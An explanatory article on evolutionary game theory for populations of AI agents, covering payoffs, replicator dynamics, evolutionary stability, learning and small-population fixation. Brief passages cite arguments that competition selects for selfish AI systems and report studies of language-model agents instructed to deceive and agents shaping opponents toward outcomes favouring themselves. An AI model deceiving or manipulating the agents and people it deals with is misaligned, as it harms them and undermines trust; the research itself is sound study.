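# Evolutionary game theory and selection pressures in populations of AI agents

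## Games, fitness and what counts as a population of AI agents

Evolutionary game theory is the mathematical study of how the mix of behaviours in a population changes when the more successful behaviours spread. Biologists developed it to explain why animals fight, share and help one another, and economists and philosophers later used it to study customs and norms. More recently, AI safety researchers have begun using it too. Developers copy, adapt, merge and retire AI models, while companies and customers keep some systems running in large numbers and drop others. If this resembles evolution closely enough, the theory should help predict which behaviours will become common among AI systems, and whether people will like the result.

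### Payoffs

A game, in the sense used here, is any situation in which one party's gain depends partly on what another party does. A payoff matrix lists the gain for every combination of choices. Suppose a firm has AI agents that handle customers' requests in pairs. On each task an agent can check its half of the work and share the result (cooperate), or skip the checking and lean on whatever the partner shares (defect). The firm then credits the agent with points:

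| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two agents that both defect get only 1 point each, while two that cooperate get 3 each. The exact payoffs can vary as long as they keep the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect (5 here), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the payoff of the exploited cooperator (0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) adds that R should exceed the average of T and S. Otherwise a pair that meets repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

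Much of the theory uses a simpler version, the donation game. A cooperator gives its partner a benefit b at a cost c to itself, with b larger than c, and a defector gives nothing and loses nothing. The payoffs are therefore T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, which *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks* describes as the more popular way to write the dilemma. Every donation game is a prisoner's dilemma, but some prisoner's dilemmas, including the firm's, can't be written as donation games. In a donation game, an agent that stops cooperating saves exactly c, whoever its partner is, whereas in the firm's matrix it gains 2 points against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. The advantage of the donation game is that a single ratio, b/c, describes how hard cooperation is to sustain.

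### From payoffs to copies

Classical game theory analyzes what a rational player would choose. In evolutionary game theory, each individual carries a strategy without having to choose it, and strategies that earn higher payoffs leave more copies. Maynard Smith (1989) wrote, "In our theory, natural selection replaces reason," in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, a short memoir about the origins of the field.

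The founding paper of evolutionary game theory, Maynard Smith and Price's *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), used a computer to simulate 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fixed fighting styles. Winning was worth 60 points and a serious injury cost 100. "Hawk", which always fights dangerously, averaged 80 points against "Mouse", which runs from danger. Against another Hawk it averaged −19.5, while a Mouse that met a Hawk averaged 19.5. Hawks therefore multiply in a population of Mice, and Mice multiply when almost all the others are Hawks. This follows from the payoffs and the mix of fighting styles in the population, without the simulated animals having to work anything out.

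The firm can run the same kind of process. Say it has 100 agents of three types, where a type (or strategy) is a way of behaving that copies keep. Forty agents always cooperate and thirty always defect. The other thirty reciprocate: they cooperate on their first task with a given partner, and after that do whatever that partner did on the task before. In the course of a month each agent works with each of the 99 others on ten tasks. Then the firm removes the ten lowest earners and replaces them with ten copies of the highest earner. The payoff matrix fixes everything that follows:

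| Month | Cooperators | Defectors | Reciprocators | Points per task (same order) | Average of all agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 2.09 / 2.74 / 2.36 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 1.79 / 2.33 / 2.15 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 1.48 / 1.93 / 1.94 | 1.84 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 | 40 | 1.48 / 1.57 / 1.94 | 1.71 |
| 5 | 0 | 50 | 50 | – / 1.20 / 1.94 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – / – / 3.00 | 3.00 |

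Defectors start out ahead because there are plenty of cooperators to exploit. As the firm copies defectors and discards cooperators, fewer cooperators are left to exploit, and in the third month the reciprocators narrowly overtake the defectors. By the tenth month only reciprocators remain. In between, average output falls by a third, even though the firm copies its best earner every month. The outcome also depends on each pair meeting for ten tasks. If each pair had met for only one, reciprocators would have behaved like cooperators, and the firm would have ended up with 100 defectors earning 1 point each.

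The table also separates payoff from fitness, which writers on AI sometimes confuse. A payoff is what an agent gains from an interaction, while fitness is the rate at which a type passes copies of itself into the next generation. After the first month the thirty defectors become forty, so their fitness is 1.33, against 0.75 for cooperators and exactly 1 for reciprocators. Some rule has to turn payoffs into copies. Here that rule is the firm's replacement policy, and a different policy would give the same agents, with the same payoffs, a different fitness. The firm's policy is rather crude because it ignores the size of a lead. The reciprocators get ten new copies in month three, when they lead the defectors by 10 points out of about 1,900, and ten again in month five, when they lead by 730.

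### Origins

The idea that machines might evolve is almost as old as Darwin's theory. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler proposed in June 1863 that usefulness to people does among machines what natural selection does among plants and animals. Butler also noted that machines still depended on people to reproduce, and recommended destroying all of them while that was possible. Biologists developed the mathematics a century later. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced "inclusive fitness", which counts an individual's effects on its relatives' reproduction as well as on its own. Because relatives tend to carry the same genes, a gene that reduces its bearer's number of offspring can still spread if it brings relatives enough extra offspring. Lewontin had applied game theory explicitly to evolution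 in 1961, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but the 1973 paper by Maynard Smith and Price made the idea of a strategy stable under selection widely known. Robert Axelrod's book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) made the repeated prisoner's dilemma famous among social scientists. Hendrycks (2023) brought the question of machine evolution into the debate on AI risk, arguing in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition between companies and between states would favour selfish systems. Hendrycks uses "fitness" for the degree to which an AI system propagates by any route, including being imitated by later systems.

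AI safety researchers have since settled on a broad vocabulary. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how a biological or artificial system evolves by influencing how it adapts to the demands of its environment. It separates these from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. If the firm never replaced any agents, they would still compete for points on every task, but the mix would stay at 40, 30 and 30. Selection pressure can also exist without competitive pressure, since the firm could rank and replace agents that never meet.

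### What there is to copy

"The firm copies its best agent" can mean different things, because a current AI agent has several layers. The model is a set of trained weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training. An instance is one running copy of that model. The scaffold is ordinary software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which to act, and the prompt is the model's written instructions. The firm's three types could be three different models or one model under three prompts. In the second case, the firm copies only text, and no weights change. The table would be the same in both cases, but if the agents share one model, a supplier that updated it could alter all 100 of them overnight.

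Instances are the cheapest to copy, and Hammond and colleagues point out that developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of them. Weights also have modified descendants. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, puts the number of models in public repositories in the millions, with more than three million on the largest, Hugging Face. Most descend from a few originals through fine-tuning (training an existing model further), distillation (training a new model on an older one's output) or merging (combining the weights of several models).

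Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, reconstructed the family trees of 1.86 million models on the same site. A model and everything derived from it form a lineage, and lineages are very uneven. In one of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives in a tree five generations deep, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own.

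A developer who trains a new model from scratch copies no weights but usually reuses much else. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the architecture, training recipe, dataset and tokenizer (the component that splits text into units) among the things descendants can inherit.

What counts as a population depends on what the analyst decides to follow. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, the population is the set of existing models and their variants. For the firm, it is 100 running agents, which might all run the same model. In Gilestro's basic model of a network trained on its predecessor's output, the "individuals" are the training examples, not AI systems. Each choice is legitimate, but a result about one kind of population does not carry over to another without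 further argument.

### Who does the copying

The word "selection" is even less settled than "population", because very different processes do the copying.

Within a training run, gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each meant to lower a measure of error. Hammond and colleagues call this the most salient selection pressure in the construction of today's strongest systems. They also liken it to the development of a single organism, which seems the better comparison, because an ordinary training run changes one set of weights and has no rival sets that could leave more or fewer copies. Training strengthens behaviours that lower the error, but this is selection only in a loose sense.

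A developer who saves several checkpoints (versions of the weights from different moments in training) and releases the one with the best test results is selecting as a cattle breeder does. In both cases, someone measures coexisting variants, and one goes on to have successors. A checkpoint's fitness depends on the test the developer uses to choose.

In a market, an AI model's fitness depends on the choices of many customers, who apply no common test. They pick a product for its price or its manner, or because a colleague uses it, and their choices together produce an outcome none of them intended. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes the resulting chain: benchmark scores drive deployment and funding, high-scoring models attract more use, and more use leads to more downstream descendants.

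Users also copy prompts, often editing them before passing them on to people who may run them on another company's model. Prompts spread more like recipes than like inherited traits in animals, and a prompt may spread because it is memorable, whether or not it works well.

Finally, a system might copy or at least redesign itself. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program whose AI agents rewrite the code they run on, test each new version and build the next generation from the versions that worked. They distinguish such "agent-directed" evolution from two older ideas, and the firm can illustrate all three. If its agents behave the same way all month and only their numbers change, the process is Darwinian. If they learn on the job and their copies keep what they learned, it is Lamarckian, after the naturalist who believed that animals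 inherit acquired traits. If each agent drafts several altered versions of itself, tests them and carries the best one forward, it is agent-directed. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) expects that even then humans will, at least initially, decide which systems get computing power, and therefore which lineages grow.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) sorts these possibilities by who is in control. In a breeder scenario, people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. The checkpoint and the firm clearly fit the breeder scenario, and a program that spread unaided from server to server would fit the ecosystem scenario. The market is harder to place because people make every choice in it but no one sets the fitness criteria.

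Boudry, a critic of the more alarming forecasts, argues in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that evolution does not by itself make AI systems selfish or dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Meeting one of these conditions does not guarantee the other. The firm had complete control over reproduction, but it bred defectors for its first two months because it had chosen to reward agents for their individual earnings.

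## Replicator dynamics, evolutionary stability and learning

In the standard model of evolutionary game theory, every agent leaves copies in proportion to what it earns, whereas the firm copied only its best earner. With that change, a single equation replaces the monthly bookkeeping, and for simple games one can solve it by hand.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a very large population contains several types. Type i has nᵢ agents out of N, so its share is xᵢ = nᵢ/N, and each of its agents leaves copies at a rate equal to its payoff fᵢ. Over a short time ε, the nᵢ agents become nᵢ(1 + εfᵢ), while the whole population grows to N(1 + εf̄), where f̄ is the average payoff. The new share is therefore xᵢ(1 + εfᵢ)/(1 + εf̄), which differs from the old one by εxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/(1 + εf̄). Dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero gives the replicator equation, which *Evolutionary game theory and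 population dynamics* derives in the same way:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The growth rate of a type's share equals its payoff minus the population's average payoff. In the firm's first month, defectors earned 2.74 points per task against an average of 2.37, so under this rule their share would start growing at a rate of 0.37. The cooperators' share would shrink at a rate of 0.28, and the reciprocators' share would hardly change.

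Taylor and Jonker published the equation in 1978, and Schuster and Sigmund later named it after Richard Dawkins's word "replicator". Hofbauer and Sigmund's *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2003) surveys many related dynamics. The equation has no mutation term, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero. Raising or lowering all payoffs by the same amount has no effect, because a type's growth rate depends only on how its payoff differs from the average.

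### Two games solved

In the donation game, let x be the share of cooperators. Agents meet at random, so everyone receives the benefit b with probability x. A cooperator earns bx − c and a defector earns bx. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −cx(1 − x)

This is negative whenever both types are present. The ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks by a factor of e every 1/c units of time, so with c = 1 a population goes from 99% cooperators to 1% in about 9.2 units. The benefit b does not appear in the equation because defectors receive as much help as cooperators do. Defectors therefore take over at the same speed even if b is a thousand times c. Cooperation can spread only if something directs more of the help to cooperators.

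There is one exception, which matters for AI models. The equation assumes that types differ in fitness only through the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory*, drop this assumption and let each type have its own growth rate without interaction. In one example, a prisoner's dilemma, defectors eliminate cooperators if both types have a growth rate of 1. If the cooperators' rate is 1.5, the two types coexist, with cooperators at about 18%. A cooperative AI model that is cheaper to run, or that comes with a popular product, could likewise persist even though defectors do better in every encounter.

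The outcome is different in Hawk-Dove, where two agents want the same prize, worth 4. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove (called "Mouse" in the 1973 paper) gives way to a Hawk and shares the prize with another Dove. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury with a payoff of −6, so each has an expected payoff of (4 − 6)/2 = −1.

| Payoff to the row agent | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
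|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 4 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 2 |

If Hawks have a share p, a Hawk earns 4 − 5p on average and a Dove earns 2 − 2p. The replicator equation is

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

The share of Hawks rises when it is below 2/3 and falls when it is above, so it settles at 2/3. In general, it settles at the prize divided by the injury cost, provided the injury cost exceeds the prize. With 2/3 Hawks, every agent earns 2/3 on average, compared with 2 in a population of Doves. Doubling the injury cost to 12 would halve the share of Hawks to 1/3 and double everyone's average payoff to 4/3, because the drop in fighting would outweigh the greater harm from each fight.

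Using the same game with different numbers, Garrido-Merchán (2026) concludes that the ratio of prize to cost determines the amount of aggression among self-interested learning agents. A developer who wants less aggression therefore has to change that ratio by redesigning the environment, rather than look for a better algorithm. The result appears in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that matches concepts in game theory to concepts in machine learning.

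### Testing whether a rare type can invade

Maynard Smith and Price asked a narrower question than the replicator equation answers. If nearly everyone uses a strategy S, can a few agents with another strategy M increase? Write E(S, M) for the payoff of S against M, and let the invaders have a small share ε. Then S earns (1 − ε)E(S, S) + εE(S, M) and M earns (1 − ε)E(M, S) + εE(M, M). Almost every encounter is with an agent using S, so the first terms decide the matter unless they are equal. S is therefore an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, for every alternative M, one of two conditions holds:

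- E(S, S) > E(M, S), or
- E(S, S) = E(M, S) and E(S, M) > E(M, M).

To apply the test one needs only the payoffs. For the firm's three types, when each pair works together on ten tasks, the points per task are:

| Payoff to the row type | Against cooperators | Against defectors | Against reciprocators |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Defector** | 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| **Reciprocator** | 3 | 0.9 | 3 |

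Among these three types, always defecting is an ESS, because defectors earn 1 against one another, while a lone reciprocator among them earns 0.9 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Reciprocating is not an ESS, because although reciprocators resist defectors, who earn 1.4 among them while reciprocators earn 3, they tie with cooperators on both ESS conditions. Cooperators can therefore become common among reciprocators by chance, a process called drift. Once cooperators exceed 44% of the population, a rare defector earns more than the 3 points everyone else gets.

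The firm ended up with 100 reciprocators even though defecting is an ESS, because an ESS is only guaranteed to resist rare invaders, and the reciprocators began as 30 of the 100 agents. In a large population made up only of these two types, reciprocators get a higher average payoff than defectors once they make up more than one in 17 agents, because they then meet one another often enough. A developer who releases a new type in large numbers can therefore displace an ESS.

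In Hawk-Dove, neither pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. A Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1 against each other, and a Hawk among Doves earns 4 while the Doves earn 2 against each other. The ESS is to fight with probability 2/3. Every invader earns the same against this strategy as the strategy earns against itself, so stability depends on the second ESS condition. Against an invader that fights with probability q, the mixed strategy earns 3(2/3 − q)² more than the invader earns against its own kind. This difference is positive unless q = 2/3.

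### Nash equilibria, rest points and cycles

The ESS is easy to confuse with two related ideas, the Nash equilibrium and the stable rest point. A strategy S is a Nash equilibrium if, when everyone plays it, no one can gain by switching alone, so that E(S, S) is at least as large as E(M, S) for every M. A rest point is a mix of types at which no share changes, and it is stable if a slightly disturbed population stays close to it. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes how these ideas are related under the replicator equation. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point, and every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium to which the population returns after a small disturbance. None of these statements holds in reverse.

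A population made up entirely of cooperators in the donation game is a rest point, because there is no defector to copy, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can also be unstable. Suppose agents earn 1 when they meet someone who uses the same data format and 0 otherwise. If half the population uses each of two formats, no one gains by switching. But if one format gains a small majority, its users earn more, and that format takes over.

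A population can also return to a mix that fails the ESS test, as in this game:

| Payoff to the row type | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| **B** | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| **C** | −1 | 3 | 0 |

When the three types have equal shares, each earns 2/3, and after a small disturbance the population spirals back to equal shares. But suppose every resident plays A, B and C with equal probability. A resident then earns −4/3 against A, while A earns 0 against itself, so A can invade. The results differ because the residents in the ESS test all keep playing the same mixture. In a population of separate types, extra agents of type A reduce type B's payoff most, and type A earns its high payoffs against type B.

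Sometimes a population never settles. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a type's growth rate is the share of the type it beats minus the share of the type that beats it. The three growth rates always add up to zero, so the product of the three shares never changes. A population that starts away from equal shares can therefore never reach them. If 40% play Rock, 35% Paper and 25% Scissors, Paper increases first, then Scissors, then Rock, and the population returns to where it began. Garrido-Merchán simulated this case in 50,000 small steps. The product changed by less than 0.02%, and Rock ended at 42%. The average payoff stays at zero throughout, so a developer who watched only the agents' average score might conclude that training had finished.

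### When average fitness rises and when it falls

It is tempting to think that selection must at least improve the average. R. A. Fisher proved a version of this in 1930, which he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. If each type's fitness is fixed and there is no mutation, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance of fitness in the population. This follows from the replicator equation in one line:

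df̄/dt = Σ fᵢxᵢ(fᵢ − f̄) = Var(f)

When generations don't overlap, *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* gives the rise in mean fitness per generation as the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Suppose half the agents leave one copy each and half leave three. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean should rise by 1/2. In the next generation, a quarter of the agents are of the first type and three quarters are of the second, which gives a mean of 2.5. The mean rises because the mix has changed, not because any agent has improved, and it stops rising when only the fittest type is left.

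Mutation can cancel the rise, since most random changes make a design worse. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* describes "survival of the flattest", in which a very fit design whose slightly altered copies mostly fail can lose to a less fit one whose altered copies still work. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this.

In games the theorem fails even without mutation, because a type's fitness changes as the mix changes. The rate at which the mean changes then has a second part:

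df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σ xᵢ(dfᵢ/dt)

In the donation game, the first part is c²x(1 − x) and the second is −bcx(1 − x). With b = 3, c = 1 and half the population cooperating, selection adds 0.25 to the rate and the loss of cooperators subtracts 0.75. Each time a defector replaces a cooperator, the population saves c but loses b, which is larger, so average payoff falls as long as both types are present. The firm's output fell for the same reason during its first months.

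If AI developers repeatedly copy the systems that score best, the average score should rise as long as each system's score doesn't depend on what the others do, as with accuracy on a fixed set of mathematics problems. The same policy can lower the average when scores do depend on other systems, as with profit from negotiating with other agents.

### Learning as selection among actions

The replicator equation also describes individual agents that learn by trial and error. Here xᵢ is the probability that an agent takes action i, rather than the share of type i in a population. Actions with a higher payoff than the agent's own average become more probable. Each learning agent corresponds to a separate population whose members are its possible actions.

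The simplest case is the economist John Cross's rule, which requires payoffs between 0 and 1. When an action with probability p earns a payoff u, the agent raises p by αu(1 − p), where α is the step size, and reduces the probability of every other action by a fraction αu of its current value.

Suppose two of the firm's agents learn in this way, with their points divided by 5 and α = 0.1, and each starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. If both cooperate on a task, each agent's probability of cooperating rises to 0.53. If both defect, it falls to 0.49. If only one defects, the defector's probability falls to 0.45, while the cooperator earns nothing and its probability stays at 0.5. Each agent is equally likely to end up in any of these four positions, and defection is reinforced more than cooperation, so the probability of cooperating falls by 0.0075 on average. The replicator equation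 gives the same change: cooperating earns 0.3 on average, the agent's overall average is 0.45, and 0.1 × 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.45) = −0.0075.

A single agent can be lucky or unlucky. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, give conditions under which this randomness disappears as the steps become smaller, so that the learner follows the replicator path. For Cross's rule, the result covers any fixed stretch of time but not the indefinite future. Ianni, in *Learning Strict Nash Equilibrium Through Reinforcement*, shows that the approximation stays good for any length of time near a strict Nash equilibrium, where any player who deviates alone gets a lower payoff. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) lists several other reinforcement schemes that also lead to the replicator equation.

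Multiplicative weights is a well-known learning algorithm related to the replicator equation. The agent adds up what each action would have earned so far, multiplies that total by a step size, and plays the action with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) describes the replicator equation as the limit of this algorithm as the step size goes to zero.

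In Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, an agent estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores the others. The temperature, τ, sets how often it explores. Karl Tuyls and colleagues showed in 2003 that, in the limit of small learning steps, Q-learning follows a replicator equation with an extra term. This term pushes the action probabilities towards equality, much as mutation keeps rare types in a population. Garrido-Merchán notes that the equation is exact for a variant that updates all the estimates at once, and approximate for ordinary Q-learning. In the donation game, the extra term keeps cooperation from dying out, and the learners settle where the ratio of cooperation to defection is e^(−c/τ). With c = 1, they cooperate 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 2% of the time at a temperature of 0.25.

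This leftover cooperation is only experimentation, but exploration can also steer agents towards cooperation when their behaviour affects the environment. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, studied actor-critic learning, in which one part of the agent estimates the value of actions and another adjusts their probabilities. In the limit of small learning steps, they again obtained a replicator term and a mutation-like exploration term. They applied the equation to a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 in which any defection ruins the environment. Both agents then earn nothing until it recovers, which has a 5% chance of happening each round. If the agents care enough about future rewards, both cooperation and defection can be stable. With little exploration, only about half of the starting points lead to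 cooperation. At an intermediate level, defection is no longer stable and every starting point leads to cooperation. Still more exploration makes the agents cooperate less reliably.

### What the match allows one to predict

This match lets researchers predict the average path of simple learners without running them. Geng and colleagues checked this with very small steps and no exploration in a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. When the agents valued only immediate rewards, or discounted the next round by half, the simulated learners stayed close to the predicted curves. When the agents gave the next round 95% of the weight of the current one, the simulated learners followed the predicted curves at first and then diverged. The equation had become chaotic, so changing the starting probabilities by a thousandth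 produced a different path. Moderate exploration removed the chaos.

Larger steps can change the outcome even in simple games. Garrido-Merchán had two multiplicative-weights learners play rock-paper-scissors with a step size of 0.1. The learners spiralled away from equal probabilities, whereas the replicator equation predicts endless cycles at a constant distance from them. Over 2,000 steps, the learners' distance, measured by a standard index of the difference between probabilities, grew from 0.04 to 1.2. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares multiplicative weights with a biological model and a model of imitation. All three have the replicator equation as their limit, but they can behave very differently in symmetric games with only two strategies.

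Mathematicians also don't know in general where the replicator equation leads in the long run. One promising approach was to draw an arrow from one outcome to another whenever a single player would gain by moving between them, and then look for groups of outcomes that no arrow leaves. Biggar and Papadimitriou found counterexamples, including one for two players, to the conjecture that each such group corresponds to exactly one long-run result of learning. The conjecture does hold for some large classes of games.

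Deep networks raise a further difficulty, because the theorems concern agents that store a separate probability for each action. In a language model every behaviour depends on the same weights, so reinforcing one response also changes others. Geng and colleagues also point out that a language model completes a task through a long sequence of small choices, and that making each choice more random may not lead it to try a different coherent plan. Garrido-Merchán argues that results about simple learners still apply to networks, because failures such as cycling come from the game and not from the network. That is plausible for the failures, since larger learners may well cycle where simple ones do, but a proof that simple learners converge does not show that a network will.

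Researchers can avoid part of this problem by treating whole trained agents as the types. They let the agents play one another, record the average payoffs, and put those into the replicator equation. The result shows which agents would spread if they were copied in proportion to their payoffs, however they had learned to play. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) takes a similar approach to language-model agents that write programs to play for them. Each agent was told to be cooperative, to deceive where that helped, or just to maximize its payoff. In direct matches, those told to deceive did not score much higher than their opponents.

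Replicator dynamics do not describe learning at all when agents try to influence what others learn. A replicator learner responds to each action's current payoff, whereas a "shaping" agent may accept a loss because of how its opponent will adapt. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language-model agents can shape their opponents through play alone. They steered opponents towards outcomes that favoured the shaper in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and chicken (another name for Hawk-Dove), and towards outcomes that were better for both in a modified prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game.

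## Small populations and the role of chance

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. With only a dozen agents, the best type can die out by chance, or a worse one can take over. Calculating how often this happens requires tracking individual copies instead of each type's share of the population.

### The Moran process

The standard model is the Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran. Suppose the firm now has N = 12 agents. At each step it does two things:

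1. It picks one agent to copy, with chances proportional to fitness. An agent with fitness 1.1 is 10% more likely to be picked than one with fitness 1.
2. It picks one of the 12 agents to remove, with equal chances for all, and puts the copy in its place.

The population stays at 12 agents, and each type gains or loses at most one agent per step. Eventually one type replaces all the others, which is called fixation.

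Start with eleven ordinary agents and one mutant, an agent of a new type, whose relative fitness is r = 1.1. On the first step the new type grows to two agents with probability 8.3% and dies out with probability 7.6%. Otherwise nothing changes. The first probability is r times the second, and that ratio stays the same however many mutants there are. It follows that each additional mutant raises the chance of a takeover by 1/r times as much as the one before. If the first mutant contributes ρ, the next contributes ρ/r, the one after that ρ/r², and so on. The N contributions must add up to 1, because a type with N agents has already taken over. The fixation probability of a single mutant is therefore

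ρ = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N)

| Relative fitness of the mutant | N = 12 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **1.1** | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| **1 (chance alone)** | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| **0.9** | 4.4% | practically 0 |

Among 1,000 agents, a 10% advantage makes a takeover 91 times as likely as it would be by chance alone, but the better type still dies out 91% of the time, usually while it has only a few copies. Among 12 agents, the same advantage makes a takeover only 1.6 times as likely, and a type that is 10% worse still replaces everyone about one time in 23. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* notes that the Moran process turns into replicator dynamics as the population size N grows without limit.

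### How a rare type can overcome an ESS

In a game, fitness depends on who else is in the population. Let A be the new type and B the resident type. A earns a against its own kind and b against B, while B earns c against A and d against its own kind. When there are i agents of type A, the average payoffs are

fᵢ = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1) for A, and

gᵢ = [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1) for B.

If these payoffs are the agents' fitness, the ratio gᵢ/fᵢ takes the place of 1/r and changes as A spreads. The fixation probability becomes

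ρ = 1/(1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ)

where k runs from 1 to N − 1 and, for each k, the product runs over i from 1 to k.

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues applied this formula to reciprocators and defectors in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, with the same payoffs as the firm's and ten rounds per pair. Because defecting is an ESS in this game, a few reciprocators can never spread under the replicator equation. Yet in a population of 12, a single reciprocator takes over with probability 15.7%, almost twice the 8.3% expected from chance alone.

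A reciprocator earns less than the defectors only until there are enough other reciprocators to cooperate with. Among 12 agents, two reciprocators already earn more than the defectors, so selection favors them once the first has been copied by chance. Among 100 agents it takes eight reciprocators, and among 1,000 it takes more than 60, with selection working against them until they reach that number. The ESS test covers only the start of this process, while the fixation probability covers all of it.

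Nowak and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter definition for finite populations. Under it, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a lone mutant has lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. In the firm of 12, defecting meets the first condition but fails the second.

### The one-third law

When payoffs have only a slight effect on fitness, there is a simple test of whether a new type does better than chance. In that case, what matters is the sum of the fitness differences fᵢ − gᵢ along the path, with the difference at i copies counted N − i times. The early stages count most because they enter more of the products in the formula. With these weights, the average share of the new type along the path is one third. In a large population, selection therefore favours type A replacing type B if A would earn more than B in a mix of one third A and two thirds B:

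a + 2b > c + 2d

Suppose each type earns more than the other when it is common. Then A earns more than B once A's share of the population passes a threshold, and the condition requires this threshold to be below 1/3, which is called the one-third law. The reciprocators' threshold is 1/17, so they meet the condition easily. With the firm's payoffs, Nowak and colleagues' condition requires more than three tasks per pair in a large population, and at least seven in a population of four.

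"Favours" is a weak word here. It means that a takeover is more likely than 1/N, which can still be very unlikely.

Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, show that the law holds if selection first becomes very weak and the population then becomes large. If the population becomes large first, selection never favours a type that earns less than the residents when it is rare. The law also assumes a constant population size, and in the simulations of *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) it could break down when the population was growing, as the number of AI agents in use often is. The law is less sensitive to the copying rule, and *Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that it holds for a very wide range of copying processes, though not for all.

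### Intensity of selection

How much payoffs affect fitness is called the intensity of selection. Nowak and colleagues write fitness as 1 − w + w × payoff. At w = 0 the game has no effect and only chance operates, while at w = 1 fitness is simply the payoff. For a single reciprocator among defectors in the firm, the formula gives these fixation probabilities:

| Agents | Chance alone (w = 0) | w = 0.1 | w = 1 |
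|---|---|---|---|
| **12** | 8.3% | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| **100** | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| **1,000** | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.07% |

In a population of 1,000 agents, reciprocators take over more often than expected by chance when selection is weak, but less often when it is strong. Under weak selection, they can drift past 60 copies despite earning less, while strong selection usually eliminates them before they reach that number. A developer who wants cooperative agents to displace defectors in a large population may therefore do better to base replacement less strictly on scores.

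Another common copying rule is the Fermi rule. An agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βD)), where D is the other agent's lead in payoff and β is the intensity of selection. With β = 0.1, a lead of one point gives a 52% chance of copying, and a lead of ten points gives 73%.

Multiplying every payoff by ten therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Under the replicator equation, this only makes the population follow the same path ten times as fast. In a finite population, it strengthens selection relative to chance, so the outcome can change.

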